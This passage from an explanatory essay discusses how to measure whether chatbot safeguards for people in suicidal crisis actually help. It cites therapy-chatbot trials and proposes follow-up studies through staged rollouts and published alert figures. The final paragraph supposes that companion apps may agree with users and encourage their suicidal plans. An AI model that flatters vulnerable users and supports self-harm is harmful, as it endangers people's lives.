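The figures from developers and auditors all measure the chatbot's replies. None measures whether the user called the crisis line, told a friend, slept or was alive a month later. Trials of safety planning followed people for six months and counted suicidal behaviour, but no comparable evidence exists for retraining, rerouting or alerts. A reply that clinicians prefer is probably better for the user, but clinicians disagree often enough that this remains an assumption.

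Researchers can run such studies, because they have already tested chatbots as treatment. Suhas and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 210 people in which a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also cite a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, in which the benefits were small and had faded three months later. Because these results concern programmes of treatment, they can't show whether a particular safeguard protects someone who turns to a general chatbot in a crisis.

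OpenAI often introduces features gradually, so it could compare users who have a safeguard with similar users who don't have it yet. With their consent, independent researchers could ask both groups a week later whether they had contacted anyone. For Trusted Contact, the company could publish how many alerts it sent, how many were mistaken, and how often the contact reached the person. These questions are intrusive, and OpenAI has reasons not to ask them because it faces dozens of lawsuits.

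Follow-up would also have to cover more than one product. If ChatGPT becomes stricter, some users may move to a companion app that agrees with them and is far more likely to encourage their plans. OpenAI's figures would then improve despite the move.
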